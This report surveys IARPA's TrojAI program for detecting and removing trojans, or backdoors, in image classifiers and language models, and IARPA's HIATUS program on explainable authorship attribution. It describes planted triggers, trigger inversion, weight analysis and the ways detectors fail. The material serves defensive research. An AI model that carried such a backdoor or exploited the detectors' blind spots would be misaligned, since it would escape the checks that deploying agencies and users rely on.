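The second experiment used sparse autoencoders, which need no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large set, in the hope that people can interpret each one. The researchers trained autoencoders on a clean language model and on one trojaned with the trigger word "playfully". They measured how much the active features for passages containing that word overlapped with those for passages without it. The overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set. If an autoencoder had learned a feature for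 the trojan, the overlap should have been lower in the trojaned model than in the clean one.

The overlap was lower in several layers. As a control, the researchers had included a harmless word, "talkative", that occurs about as often as the trigger, and the overlap was also lower in comparisons between completely harmless passages. The difference therefore had nothing to do with the trojan, and without the control they could easily have reported a success. They do not rule out that a sparse autoencoder could learn such a feature. They suggest using more knowledge of the trojan during training, which an agency checking an unfamiliar model would not have.

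## IARPA's TrojAI program and the search for hidden triggers

The researchers in most of these experiments knew that their networks contained trojans. An agency that receives a classifier from a contractor does not know whether it contains one, and often has no access to the training data. It has to find out by examining the network itself, perhaps with a few ordinary images to run through it. IARPA funded work on this problem through its Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) program, which it announced in February 2019 and started in 2020. Reese and colleagues wrote the program's final report, dated January 2026.

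IARPA's *TrojAI* web page gives the example of a network that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. A trojan could make it classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. Ordinary accuracy tests would miss this if no test image contained the patch.

Protecting the training data would prevent some trojans, but IARPA considers this impractical for the huge public datasets that developers now use. Many developers also start from a network that someone else has published, and a trojan in it can survive when they adapt the network to a new task. TrojAI therefore concentrated on inspecting finished models. The chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International led the research teams, which also included several universities.

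### How NIST tested the detectors

In this program, a detector is software that examines a network and outputs the probability that it contains a trojan. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the detectors. Over the whole program, the testers built 19,264 networks and put trojans in about half of them. The smallest had only a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

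The program ran in rounds, each on one kind of model or task. It began with image classifiers and moved on to text classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors, game-playing agents and finally large language models. In each round, NIST published some labelled networks for the teams to learn from and withheld others for testing. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 public networks and 200 hidden ones. The first round on large language models, in April 2024, had 12 of each, partly because the testers wanted detectors that worked with few examples.

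Teams uploaded their detectors to NIST, which ran them on machines cut off from the internet and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The teams never saw the hidden networks, so they could not inspect them by hand or tune a detector to a particular one. Researchers outside the program could enter too, and IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* says the datasets are open to everyone.

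At first NIST scored detectors mainly by cross-entropy, −ln(q), where q is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and the early rounds set a target of half that. Cross-entropy penalizes overconfidence heavily. For a clean network, a detector that reports a 90 percent chance of a trojan scores 2.3, while one that reports 99.9 percent scores 6.9, although an agency would reject the network in both cases. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, so NIST switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how well a detector ranks trojaned networks above clean ones.

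It was also hard to decide what counts as a trojan. A network that keeps mistaking one traffic sign for another may have a trojan or may just be badly trained. Ordinary networks have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often slightly, to cause a mistake, and these can look just like triggers to a detector. The testers tried to limit both problems by building accurate networks that were fairly resistant to adversarial examples. False alarms were a major difficulty throughout the program, according to Reese and colleagues.

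### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for signs of a trojan in a network's weights without running the network. ICSI's version has four steps:

1. Collect networks of the same general kind, some clean and some trojaned, with labels.
2. Summarise each layer's weights with statistics such as the minimum, maximum, mean and spread. Some versions add singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.
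3. Train an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to tell the two groups apart from these statistics.
4. Compute the same statistics for the new network and run the classifier on them.

A method from the University of California, San Diego shows why a trojan might leave a mark on a network. The network's last layer has one row of weights for each category, and it multiplies that row by the network's final embedding to get the category's raw score. In many networks the embedding contains no negative numbers. If a trigger is supposed to turn any image into a "bus", the bus category must get the highest score for a much wider range of embeddings than the other categories do. Training tends to achieve this by giving the bus row too many positive weights.

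The researchers add up each row and apply Dixon's Q test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. Suppose five categories have row sums of 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6 and 5.1. Then

Q = (5.1 − 2.6) / (5.1 − 2.1) = 0.83

Five values drawn from a normal distribution would give a Q above about 0.71 only 5 percent of the time, so the fifth category is suspicious. The method is quick and gives a reason for its result, but it was designed for triggers that work on every kind of image.

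Another team searched all the weights for the 1,000 that best separated clean from trojaned networks, then fitted a simple linear classifier to them. When the networks had all started from the same published model, the team first subtracted that model's weights, leaving only the changes made by later training.

This approach works poorly when networks start from different weights. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the order of the weights but not what the network computes, so the 500th weight in one network may not correspond to the 500th in another. The team therefore sorted each block of weights by size before comparing them. Sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digit networks that had started from random weights, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on a set of traffic sign networks. But sorting also discards each weight's position, which can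 be informative when networks derive from the same original network. In one TrojAI round, sorting lowered the score for one type of image network from 1.0 to 0.80.

When an analyst cannot read a network, weight analysis gives her a second model's estimate of the probability that it contains a trojan, but doesn't show what the trojan does or what sets it off. A team from Peraton and Indiana University acknowledged this drawback and suggested using weight analysis as a quick first screen, then searching the suspicious networks for a trigger.

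### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by working backwards from the network's outputs. The basic method for images comes from Neural Cleanse, a defence that predates TrojAI. It looks for the smallest patch that makes the network put many different images in the same category.

The search uses a mask m, which says how strongly the patch covers each pixel, from 0 to 1, and a pattern p, which gives the patch's colours. A stamped image is

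x' = (1 − m)⊙x + m⊙p

where x is the original image and ⊙ again means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For a suspected target category t, the program looks for the m and p that minimise

Σ −ln f_t(x'_i) + λ Σ m

The first sum runs over the test images, and f_t is the class score for t. It is small when nearly all the stamped images get a high score for that category. The second sum adds up the mask over all the pixels, so it penalises large patches, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The procedure is as follows:

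1. Choose a target category and some clean images from the other categories.
2. Start with a random patch and stamp it on every image.
3. Run the network, then use a backward pass to find how each pixel of the patch affects the result.
4. Adjust the patch slightly so that more images move to the target category and the patch gets smaller.
5. Repeat until the patch stops improving, and record its size.
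6. Do the same for every other category and compare the sizes.

Some patch will make even a clean network classify any image as a bus, since a picture of a bus could cover the whole image. But the patch usually has to be fairly large, because it must supply enough evidence of a bus to outweigh whatever else is in the image. A trojan lets a much smaller patch work. Suppose the smallest patches that work for five categories cover 900, 1,000, 1,050, 1,100 and 60 pixels. The median is 1,000, and the median distance from it is 100. The fifth patch is 940 pixels below the median, more than nine times the median distance, so the network probably has a special rule for that category.

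Unlike weight analysis, this gives the analyst a patch she can test by pasting it onto new images and counting how many change category. The patch may look like coloured static instead of the original trigger, the problem FEUD was meant to solve, but it still shows which category is affected and how easily.

The search can take a long time because it has to cover every category. Some triggers work only on images of one category, so a thorough search has to try every pair of source and target categories, or 999,000 pairs for a network with 1,000 categories. Purdue University's K-Arm saves time by working briefly on one category and then choosing where to continue, based on how small each patch is and how quickly it is shrinking. This reduced scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with two earlier methods. K-Arm considers the speed of shrinking because size alone can be misleading early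 in the search. In one trojaned network, the true target's patch was larger than many others until the fifth round.

Small patches can also change the classification in clean networks. If two categories differ in only one detail, changing that detail will turn one into the other. Purdue's Ex-Ray checks for this by comparing the patch's effect inside the network with the natural difference between the two categories. The researchers give the example of two men, Alex and Brian, who look alike except for their noses. If a patch makes the network classify Alex as Brian by giving him Brian's nose, that is not a sign of a trojan, but it is if the patch is a yellow square. Ex-Ray improved the overall accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 percent.

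The basic search also assumes that the trigger is small and in one place. Some TrojAI networks responded to a colour filter over the whole image, which no small patch can reproduce. To find such filters, teams searched for changes in the network's internal activity, or let the program learn a transformation of the whole image. SRI's TopoTrigger improved the search for ordinary patches by penalising scattered ones, which made the recovered triggers more compact and more like something a person would use.

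### Searching for words

Text is harder to search because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot make a word slightly more like another word. Purdue's DBS method gets around this by temporarily allowing blends. It represents an unknown trigger word as a weighted mixture of the embeddings of all the words and word parts in the model's vocabulary, which has 30,522 entries in BERT, a widely used language model. The weight of entry j is

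a_j = exp(u_j / T) / Σ_k exp(u_k / T)

where the program adjusts the numbers u and T is the "temperature". With two entries and u values of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. At a temperature of 0.1, the first weight is over 0.9999, so the mixture is practically a single word. Starting at a low temperature tends to trap the search at a wrong word. DBS therefore lowers the temperature gradually, which lets the program compare many words before it settles on one.

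Large language models add another difficulty because they produce text instead of choosing from a list of categories. Purdue's BAIT searches for the hidden response without identifying the trigger. It adds one candidate word to the end of each of a set of harmless prompts and checks how the model would continue. A clean model's continuation depends on the prompt, but if a trojaned model has learned a fixed response, the first word of that response can be enough to make the rest likely, whatever the prompt. BAIT tries every entry in the vocabulary as the first word and flags the model if it finds a sequence that stays unusually probable across the prompts.

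BAIT reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 in a test that included 122 open models, about half of them trojaned. Older search methods that the researchers had adapted for the task averaged 0.61. BAIT also shows an analyst the output a trojaned model would produce when triggered, which may be more useful than the trigger for judging how much harm the model could do.

### Results by type and size of model

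The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in seven rounds. The sizes are averages calculated from each dataset's total size. The scores come from different teams and are only roughly comparable.

| Round | Average size of a model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware detectors, December 2022 | 0.2 MB | 0.99 | Not given |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 145 MB | 0.99 | 0.86 |
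| Object detectors, August 2022 | 149 MB | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Models for several text tasks, January 2022 | 252 MB | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 295 MB | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question-answering models, August 2023 | 572 MB | 0.97 | Not given |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12,700 MB | Not given | 1.00 |

The final report calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. Larger models make weight analysis harder for two reasons. A trojan's effect can be spread over more weights, so each one changes less and the difference is lost in ordinary variation. A larger model also yields more statistics, so the detector needs more example networks to learn which ones matter, and large networks are expensive to build. Trigger inversion avoids both problems because it tests behaviour, and the trigger has to change the network's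 answer regardless of the network's size.

Size is only part of the explanation, though. The question-answering models were larger than any of the object detectors, yet weight analysis scored 0.97 on them. It helped that the team could subtract the weights of a published original, as the score was 0.90 without this step. The August 2022 object detection round used one dataset and two network designs, while the February 2023 round used several of each. The Purdue team thinks the narrower range in August favoured detectors trained on examples. Weight analysis may therefore work well on a large model if an agency has the original, but poorly on a medium-sized model it knows nothing about.

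Trigger inversion can take too long on object detectors. The August 2022 round allowed ten minutes per network, but existing scanners needed about 50 hours on average. Purdue's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by first choosing the most promising pairs of categories, then focusing on the parts of the image that responded most. The quality of the implementation also matters. In the image round of February 2021, three teams' trigger inversion methods scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

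The perfect score for large language models comes from only 12 test models, too few to show that a detector would rarely fail on others. The result was not luck, since a detector that guessed would rank the 12 perfectly only once in 924 tries if half of them had trojans. But the trojans in that round were easy to spot because each had a fixed trigger and a fixed response. A model given the word "mercury" would complete its own trigger phrase, "mercury laboratory thermometer". In later rounds the testers used trojans with no fixed wording, such as one that made a model answer a question correctly and then drift into advertising an invented product. BAIT would probably struggle with these because it looks for one fixed sequence.

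The tests also had a far higher share of trojaned networks than an agency is likely to encounter. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of trojaned networks and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. If half the networks have trojans, 90 percent of its alarms are correct. If one network in 1,000 has a trojan, about one alarm in 112 is correct, by the formula from the SKYNET example. An agency would need to follow up each alarm with evidence it can verify, which is a good reason to prefer a method that produces a trigger.

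### Looking inside a trojaned model

Some teams looked for the internal mechanism of a trojan. Researchers at SRI and its partners found that in trojaned BERT models, the trigger word attracts most of the attention regardless of the rest of the sentence. Attention is the weight the model gives to each word when it interprets the others. Other researchers trained a second classifier on attributions, including integrated gradients. In the PDF malware round, it distinguished trojaned detectors from clean ones with a ROC-AUC of up to 0.99. Attributions that a person finds hard to interpret may therefore still contain a statistical sign of a trojan. But the classifier needed labelled examples of trojaned networks, and its developers warn that the results depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

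In the final report's interpretability studies, described in the previous section, sparse autoencoders gave no evidence of a feature for the trojan, even with 16,384 features per layer. Linear probes did detect active trojans, but needed labelled examples of the trigger at work. Trigger inversion might supply these. An agency that had recovered a working trigger could use it to generate examples, train a probe and monitor the model in use, although the quality of the recovered trigger would limit how well the probe worked.

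In a further study, Reese and colleagues tested detectors on less reliable trojans. The usual measure of reliability is the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted response. Some detectors that scored perfectly on reliable trojans performed close to chance on less reliable ones. Trigger inversion can fail here because it searches for a change that affects nearly every input, and an unreliable trojan may not have one. If one of these detectors finds no trojan, that is evidence only against trojans about as reliable as those in its tests.

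### Natural trojans

A network can acquire a hidden weakness without anyone planting it if it learns a spurious cue, such as recognizing cows by the grass they usually stand on. The final report calls such weaknesses "natural trojans" because an adversary who discovers one can exploit it much like a planted trigger.

Reese and colleagues looked for them in overhead images from Functional Map of the World, the dataset behind the solar farm example. They found that a network's errors on military facilities varied with the hour when the satellite took the image. For images taken between 8:00 and 9:00, they report a score of z = −14.3.

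A z-score is normally the difference between an observed and an expected value, divided by the standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation. If the z-score here was calculated this way, the result for that hour differed from the expected value by more than 14 standard errors, so coincidence is practically ruled out.

The z-score does not show how large the difference was, because it also depends on the number of images. If a network normally classifies about 80 percent of military facilities correctly, a z-score of about 14.3 in absolute value could come from a difference of 10 percentage points across 3,270 images or 5 points across 13,090 images. An analyst who wants to know how far to trust the network at that hour needs the error rate.

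The cause may be shadows, which are longer early in the morning and change how buildings look from above. The hour could also be a proxy for something else, such as which satellite took the picture. If the dataset records universal time instead of local time, the hour partly indicates longitude, since many imaging satellites pass over each place at about the same local time. The network might then be worse at recognising military facilities in a certain region. Comparing images of the same sites at different hours would help separate these explanations.

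A heat map of one image would be unlikely to reveal this weakness, because nothing in the image marks the time as 8:30. Sorting the errors by time of day is simpler and does reveal it. An agency could also sort errors by anything else it knows about its images, such as the satellite, season or region, without access to the network's weights. It would have to correct for the number of comparisons, since among hundreds of groups some will look unusual by chance. A score as large as 14.3 would still stand out after any such correction.

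Natural trojans also make it harder to interpret an alarm. When trigger inversion finds a small patch that makes a network classify military facilities as shopping malls, the cause may be sabotage or a flaw in the training data. The distinction matters when an agency is deciding whether to investigate the supplier, but much less when it is deciding whether to use the network, because the patch fools the network either way.

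### Transfer between domains

Detectors that did well in one round often did badly in another, even when the task was the same. NIST tested this by running the detectors from three image classification rounds on the networks from all three. One team's detector for the December 2020 round worked well on that round but poorly on the ones before and after it. Another group, which included Purdue, gradually produced detectors that worked on more than one round.

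Moving from images to text was harder still. A method's general idea might carry over, but adapting it took significant work. Reese and colleagues attribute this to fundamental differences in data and model structure. An agency should therefore not assume that a good detector for image classifiers will also work on the model that sorts its documents.

NIST also wanted to know which properties of a network caused each detector to fail, which meant explaining the detectors themselves. It treated them as black boxes and tried several kinds of charts, but these could not show interactions among many properties. A more mathematical method required arbitrary cut-offs, and its findings did not hold up when NIST tried another approach. NIST then trained a decision tree to imitate each detector and measured how well the tree reproduced the detector's results. Like ProPublica's model of COMPAS, such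 a tree may predict a detector's mistakes but misrepresent their causes.

### Removing a trojan

Discarding an expensive model because of one trojan is often impractical, so IARPA extended the program in 2022 to include removal. The testers measured success with a score called fidelity:

Fidelity = [(S_before − S_after) / S_before] × (A_after / A_before)

S is the attack success rate and A is the accuracy on ordinary inputs. If a repair reduces the attack success rate from 90 to 10 percent and the accuracy from 95 to 90 percent, the fidelity is 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.84. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so the score depends only on how much accuracy the repair preserves.

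For image classifiers, the best method in the final report corrects the network's internal activity as it processes each image. Its fidelity is 0.94 in the report's text and 0.97 in a table. Removing suspicious weights scored 0.52 and left the clean networks with an accuracy of only 51 percent, so an agency that removed weights as a precaution could ruin a good classifier.

Large language models were much harder to repair. The best entry on the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce had a fidelity of 0.52, and the trojans still worked 66 percent of the time after the repair. Even that fidelity score overstates the method's success. The averages in the table imply that 12 of the 21 test models had trojans and 9 were clean. An unchanged clean model scores 1, so leaving every model alone would have scored 9/21, or 0.43.

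The final report concludes that complete removal of trojans is an unsolved problem and that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. Its outlook is even worse for large language models, for which it describes traditional detection as obsolete and computationally infeasible. The number of possible text inputs is too large to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a phrase. The perfect scores of April 2024 are consistent with this assessment because the trojans in that round were simple.

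The report recommends that agencies and other organisations have models tested before use by a dedicated team or certification body, check where models and data come from, filter inputs, and continue monitoring. Some of these measures don't depend on finding the trigger, so they would help even if no detector worked. IARPA's program page lists no successor to TrojAI.

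## IARPA's HIATUS program and explanations of authorship

In September 2022, while TrojAI was still running, IARPA launched HIATUS (Human Interpretable Attribution of Text Using Underlying Structure), a program on classifying texts by author. Its systems have to give users reasons for linking a text to an author. *IARPA Kicks off Research Into Linguistic Fingerprint Technology* (2022), a press release from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists countering foreign influence campaigns and identifying counterintelligence risks among the possible uses.

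In Defense One's *AI Could Match 'Fingerprints' of Texts To Their Authors* (2022), Timothy McKinnon, the program's manager, explained why authorship attributions need reasons. Neural language models identify authors quickly and well, but nobody really understands how, and he wanted to verify that they were not "picking up on spurious stuff". Human experts can give reasons but work slowly. Older statistical models are easier to inspect, but McKinnon said they perform poorly on texts from different genres.

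### Tasks, teams and targets

The call for proposals, IARPA's *Human Interpretable Attribution of Text using Underlying Structure (HIATUS) Program* (2022), set each team three tasks:

- Representing style: turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts by one author get similar numbers whatever their topic or genre.
- Attributing authorship: use these numbers to estimate how likely it is that two texts have the same author, who may be a person or a text-generating program.
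- Protecting privacy: rewrite a text so that attribution systems no longer link it to its author, while keeping it fluent and preserving its meaning.

Six organisations lead the teams: Charles River Analytics, Leidos, Raytheon BBN, SRI International, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest National Laboratories and a University of Maryland laboratory evaluate their systems. They run each team's software on texts it was not trained on, and test the team's privacy system against the other teams' attribution systems.

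IARPA gives the program's length as 45 months from late 2022, in phases of 21, 12 and 12 months. On that schedule it ended around the middle of 2026. According to IARPA's *HIATUS* (2024), a fact sheet, the opening phase covered only English and the later ones added other languages. The texts were also meant to get shorter, from more than 700 words to 20 or 30. These were the main targets, where "long texts" means those of more than 700 words:

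| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long texts: chance that the top eight search results include one by the same author | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| Long texts: chance that the top result is by the same author | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Long texts: same-author texts accepted, at a given false-alarm rate | 85% at 10% | 85% at 5% | 90% at 1% |
| All texts: cut in a rival system's acceptance rate after rewriting | 20% | 40% | 70% |

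An analyst would need more than a score because of the same base-rate problem as in the SKYNET example. IARPA's (2024) guide to the Phase 1 development data lists 37,102 texts from websites. In a search of that many texts by other people, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent would produce about 3,700 wrong matches, and even 1 percent would produce about 370.

IARPA set no numerical target for explanations. It objected that existing methods mostly highlight the words a model attends to without identifying a linguistic feature, such as a type of sentence structure. It suggested two ways to test an explanation. In the first, people could re-rank the top search results using only the explanations, and the evaluators could compare their accuracy with the system's. In the second, people could use an explanation to edit a text and see whether the system still recognised the author. The editing test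 gives better evidence of faithfulness because it shows whether the features in the explanation affect the system's output.

IARPA's program page does not give any team's scores, so the public evidence comes mainly from papers by the teams themselves.

### How a neural authorship model compares two texts

Several of these papers use LUAR, a neural network that turns a text into an embedding. It is trained on texts whose authors are known, so that texts by the same author have closer embeddings than texts by different authors.

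Alshomary, Ri and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution*, trained LUAR further on texts from HIATUS. They used batches of 48 pairs, each by one author. For a text with embedding a, whose partner has embedding b, the usual form of the error they minimised is

−ln [exp(s·cos(a, b)) / Σ_j exp(s·cos(a, b_j))]

where the sum runs over the partners of all 48 texts and s is a fixed number. This is the softmax function again, and the error is small when the network can pick out the true partner from the 48 candidates. The cosine similarity, cos(a, b), measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

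cos(a, b) = Σ_i a_i·b_i / (|a|·|b|)

Here |a| is the length of the vector a, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result ranges from −1, when the two vectors point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point in the same direction.

Suppose an anonymous post has the embedding (2, 1, 2), a text by writer A has (2, 2, 1), and a text by writer B has (1, −2, 2). All three vectors have length 3. The post's similarity to A's text is (4 + 2 + 2) / 9 = 0.89, and its similarity to B's is (2 − 2 + 4) / 9 = 0.44. With a threshold of 0.7, the system would attribute the post to A and not to B.

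An analyst could break the 0.89 down into 0.44 from the first number, 0.22 from the second and 0.22 from the third, but this would not explain the decision. Training doesn't give any of the three numbers a meaning, because the error depends only on the similarities. Rotating the first two axes by 45 degrees changes the post to (2.12, −0.71, 2) and A's text to (2.83, 0, 1). Their similarity is still 0.89, but now 0.67 comes from the first number and nothing from the second. Both versions are equally good embeddings, yet they break down the same decision differently. Real embeddings are much longer, with 128 numbers in the network that Alshomary and colleagues trained.

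They tested it on writers who had posted in more than one genre, which is harder than matching texts of one kind. Its equal error rate, measured at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the same share of pairs, was 2 percent, compared with 6 percent for the original LUAR. Average precision, which is 1 if every true match ranks above every false one, was only 0.59. The likely reason is again the base rate, since pairs by different authors vastly outnumber pairs by the same author.

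A high similarity may also come from something other than style, such as topic. Alshomary and colleagues found that the distances between authors in their network correlated strongly with differences in topic, though even more strongly with differences in style. The comparison probably favours style, because they derived the style descriptions from the network's own embeddings.

The HIATUS data may contain another spurious cue. Few people publish under one name in several genres, so the Maryland laboratory recruited writers to produce board game reviews, instructions, citizen journalism and forum posts about literature and science. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (2025) notes that the texts a system has to match always come from these recruits. The recruits submitted Word files, while the other texts came from websites, and IARPA warns that converting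 them to plain text may have left different spacing in the two groups. A network could therefore rank the right texts higher partly because their spacing matched. An explanation in terms of style would not reveal this, so it is safer to standardise the spacing, as IARPA suggests.

Ninety percent of the recruits were under 40 and half had a graduate degree, so results on their texts may not carry over to posts on an extremist forum, for example.

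### Building the decision on readable features

One way to explain an attribution is to compute the similarity from features that people can read. For example, Charles River Analytics' *AUTHOR* project uses grammatical features, such as the passive voice, as well as words.

Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy in *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (2025). They used Gram2vec, a program that counts more than 600 features, including punctuation marks, function words such as "when", and pairs of neighbouring parts of speech. It expresses each frequency as a number of standard deviations above or below the average and compares two texts by cosine similarity. An analyst can trace every number to the words that produced it. Zeng and colleagues rule out features such as "formality" because reasonable readers could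 disagree about whether a text has them.

They compared Gram2vec with LUAR by ROC-AUC, and also tested a combination of the two:

| Texts | Gram2vec | LUAR | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Fan fiction | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Russian forum comments | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

On the English texts, the readable features alone did about 0.2 worse than LUAR, a far larger gap than the 0.017 that Selbæk and Hammer found for tabular data. The combination recovers most of the difference. It starts with Gram2vec's similarity s, uses a neural network to predict how wrong s is, and adds the predicted correction r. Zeng and colleagues also calculate an "interpretability confidence", meant to show how much of the result comes from the readable part. When the system decides that two texts have the same author, this is

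(1 + s) / (1 + s + |r|)

In one example, the same author wrote two passages of fan fiction. Gram2vec gave them a similarity of 0.20 and the network added 0.82, for a total of 1.02, well above the threshold of 0.5. The interpretability confidence is 1.20 / 2.02 = 0.59. The system can show that both passages use the passive voice unusually often and contain no commas, and these features actually contributed to the 0.20.

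But with a similarity of 0.20, Gram2vec alone would have classified the authors as different. The network's correction reversed this result, and the network is as much a black box as LUAR. An analyst who reads that the result is 59 percent interpretable could easily think that grammar determined it. The formula measures the readable contribution from −1, the lowest possible similarity, so two texts with a grammatical similarity of 0 and a correction of 1 would still score 0.5. This makes the average of 0.65 on Reddit less impressive than it sounds.

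Readable features can also reflect the topic. In another example, one writer often put an adjective before a proper noun, as in "fallen Master" and "wounded Padawan". This could be a personal habit, or it could be because Star Wars stories contain many titles. The analyst can at least see the phrases and judge, which she cannot do with LUAR's numbers.

More sophisticated features can take a long time to compute. *Scaling Up Authorship Attribution* (Striebel, Edikala and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Leidos and Indiana University that uses frame semantics, which identifies the kind of situation a word evokes (its "frame") and who plays which part in it. In "John suffered an injury", for instance, "suffered" evokes a catastrophe that happens to John. The program that finds these frames handled only about five sentences per second, so with it the whole system would have taken about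 eight times the 12 hours IARPA allowed.

The team ran the program on four graphics processors at once and limited it to fewer alternative analyses of each sentence. In a test with 400 Reddit authors, these changes cut the running time from 1,457 to 368 seconds. Precision among the top eight results was 0.255, compared with 0.231 before.

An even faster setting took 175 seconds. On a standard test set, it recognised only 50 percent of the words that evoke a frame, down from 71 percent, but its precision on the Reddit authors was still 0.240. The attribution may therefore depend little on the frames. In the full system, the network learns to predict frames during training, but the system compares texts using only the network's embeddings. It can later predict readable features from an embedding and highlight the relevant words, but this is closer to a post-hoc explanation than to a decision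 based on frames.

### Describing an embedding space in words

The other approach keeps the neural model and tries to describe what its embeddings mean. Alshomary and colleagues assume that the model places texts with similar styles in the same region of the embedding space, so that a description of the region can serve as an explanation. Their method has five steps:

1. Average the embeddings of each author's training texts.
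2. Group authors with nearby averages into clusters, and use the centre of each cluster as a reference point.
3. Have a language model describe the style of every training text, then shorten the descriptions and merge those with nearly the same meaning.
4. For each cluster, find the style features that are more common in its texts than in the training data as a whole.
5. Compute a new text's cosine similarity to each reference point, and describe the text with the features of the closest clusters. To explain a match between two texts, combine the features of the clusters closest to each.

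The training data contained 15,822 texts by 4,142 authors and yielded 1,470 style features, including "passive voice" and "mathematical equations". The use of equations depends at least as much on the topic as on the writer.

The researchers measured agreement with the model by replacing each text's embedding with its similarities to the reference points and scoring pairs of texts again. The new scores correlated at 0.79 with the original ones, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. Reference points from two existing catalogues of style features gave 0.29 and 0.23, and random points gave 0.38. The replacement still lost information, since it raised the equal error rate from 2 to about 6 percent.

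This test uses only the positions of the clusters, not their style descriptions, so shuffling the descriptions among the clusters would leave the correlation at 0.79. The result is good evidence that the reference points preserve much of the model's behaviour, but it does not test whether the descriptions capture what the model responds to.

To test the descriptions, the researchers had three annotators rate how often style features appeared in 40 new texts, from 1 (nowhere in the text) to 3 (often). Features from the closest cluster averaged 2.41, and those from the most distant cluster averaged 2.10. The closest cluster's features had the higher average in 72 percent of the texts. The descriptions therefore fit better than chance, but many, such as "Tone is friendly", are so general that they suit almost any text.

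In another experiment, four annotators had to choose which of three texts was by the same author as a fourth. On the cases the model got right, their average accuracy was 57 percent without explanations and 77 percent with them. Agreement between annotators rose from a kappa of 0.03, practically chance, to 0.45.

The gain of 20 percentage points rests on very few answers. The individual scores look like fractions of six or seven cases, so two or three more correct answers would account for even the largest improvement. The descriptions may also have revealed the model's answer, because texts with nearby embeddings tend to get similar descriptions. The model was right in all of these cases, so annotators could score well just by following it, a problem that Bansal and colleagues avoided by using a less accurate AI. In the 20 percent of all cases where the model was wrong, the annotators failed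 to find the right author with or without an explanation. This result matters most to an analyst, who needs an explanation to help her notice when the model is wrong.

### True of both texts, but not the reason

A description of style may be true of both texts even if the model matched them on some other basis. This is especially likely in authorship analysis because any two texts share many features. Zeng and colleagues raise this objection to both the cluster descriptions and the explanations a language model generates for its own attributions.

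*IXAM*, a newer tool (Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), lets the user explore the embeddings on a two-dimensional map, select a region, get a list of its common style features, and highlight them in the texts. In a demonstration, a model matches an unknown Reddit user with one of three candidates. The tool finds that both writers use exclamation marks, express uncertainty, address the reader directly and quote a lot.

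Both also write about programming and phone apps, while the other two candidates write about subjects such as music, gaming computers and racism. The explanation omits this because the tool identifies only features of style. The model in the demonstration was designed to ignore topic, so it may well have matched the two writers by style, but the tool could have given the same list if the model had matched them by subject.

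The user could help settle the question by removing the exclamation marks and running the model again. If the similarity fell from 0.89 to 0.88, the marks hardly mattered, but if it fell to 0.50, they probably did. She could then restore them and change the subject from phone apps to gardening. Alshomary and colleagues suggest testing edits in future work, and concede that IXAM's explanations might not be faithful.

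In the user study, three graduate students judged whether the model was right in five cases with IXAM and five with fixed cluster descriptions. They were correct 87 percent of the time with either. When the model was wrong, their confidence averaged 3.2 out of 5 with IXAM and 4.3 with the fixed descriptions. The lower confidence with IXAM is encouraging, but each student saw only two of the model's errors with each system, and all of them used IXAM second, after a demonstration by one of its developers.

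The students also agreed more about which style features mattered, with an overlap of 38 percent compared with 3 percent. This is evidence that IXAM's explanations are plausible, but it does not test whether they are faithful.

Other work from the program changes the model itself. Alshomary's *Explainability for Authorship Attribution Analysis* describes iBERT, a network that he and his colleagues designed to produce interpretable embeddings. The goal of *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) is a representation that keeps different properties of a text in separate parts. If such a model kept topic out of the part it used for attribution, an analyst could rule out one of the most common spurious cues, but she would still have to test the separation on texts from new topics and genres.

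### Exposing and protecting anonymous writers

A system that identifies the author of a disinformation campaign could also identify a dissident or a whistleblower. Alshomary and colleagues acknowledge that authorship models can reveal who wrote an online text, and argue that explanations at least help users see when an attribution is baseless.

IARPA answers that privacy protection is part of the program. IARPA's *HIATUS* (2022), an article about the launch, notes that some people would be in danger if hostile parties identified their writing. McKinnon expected competition between attribution and privacy systems to improve both quickly. The call for proposals also required each team to plan how it would protect personal data. The evaluators removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses from the texts they collected.

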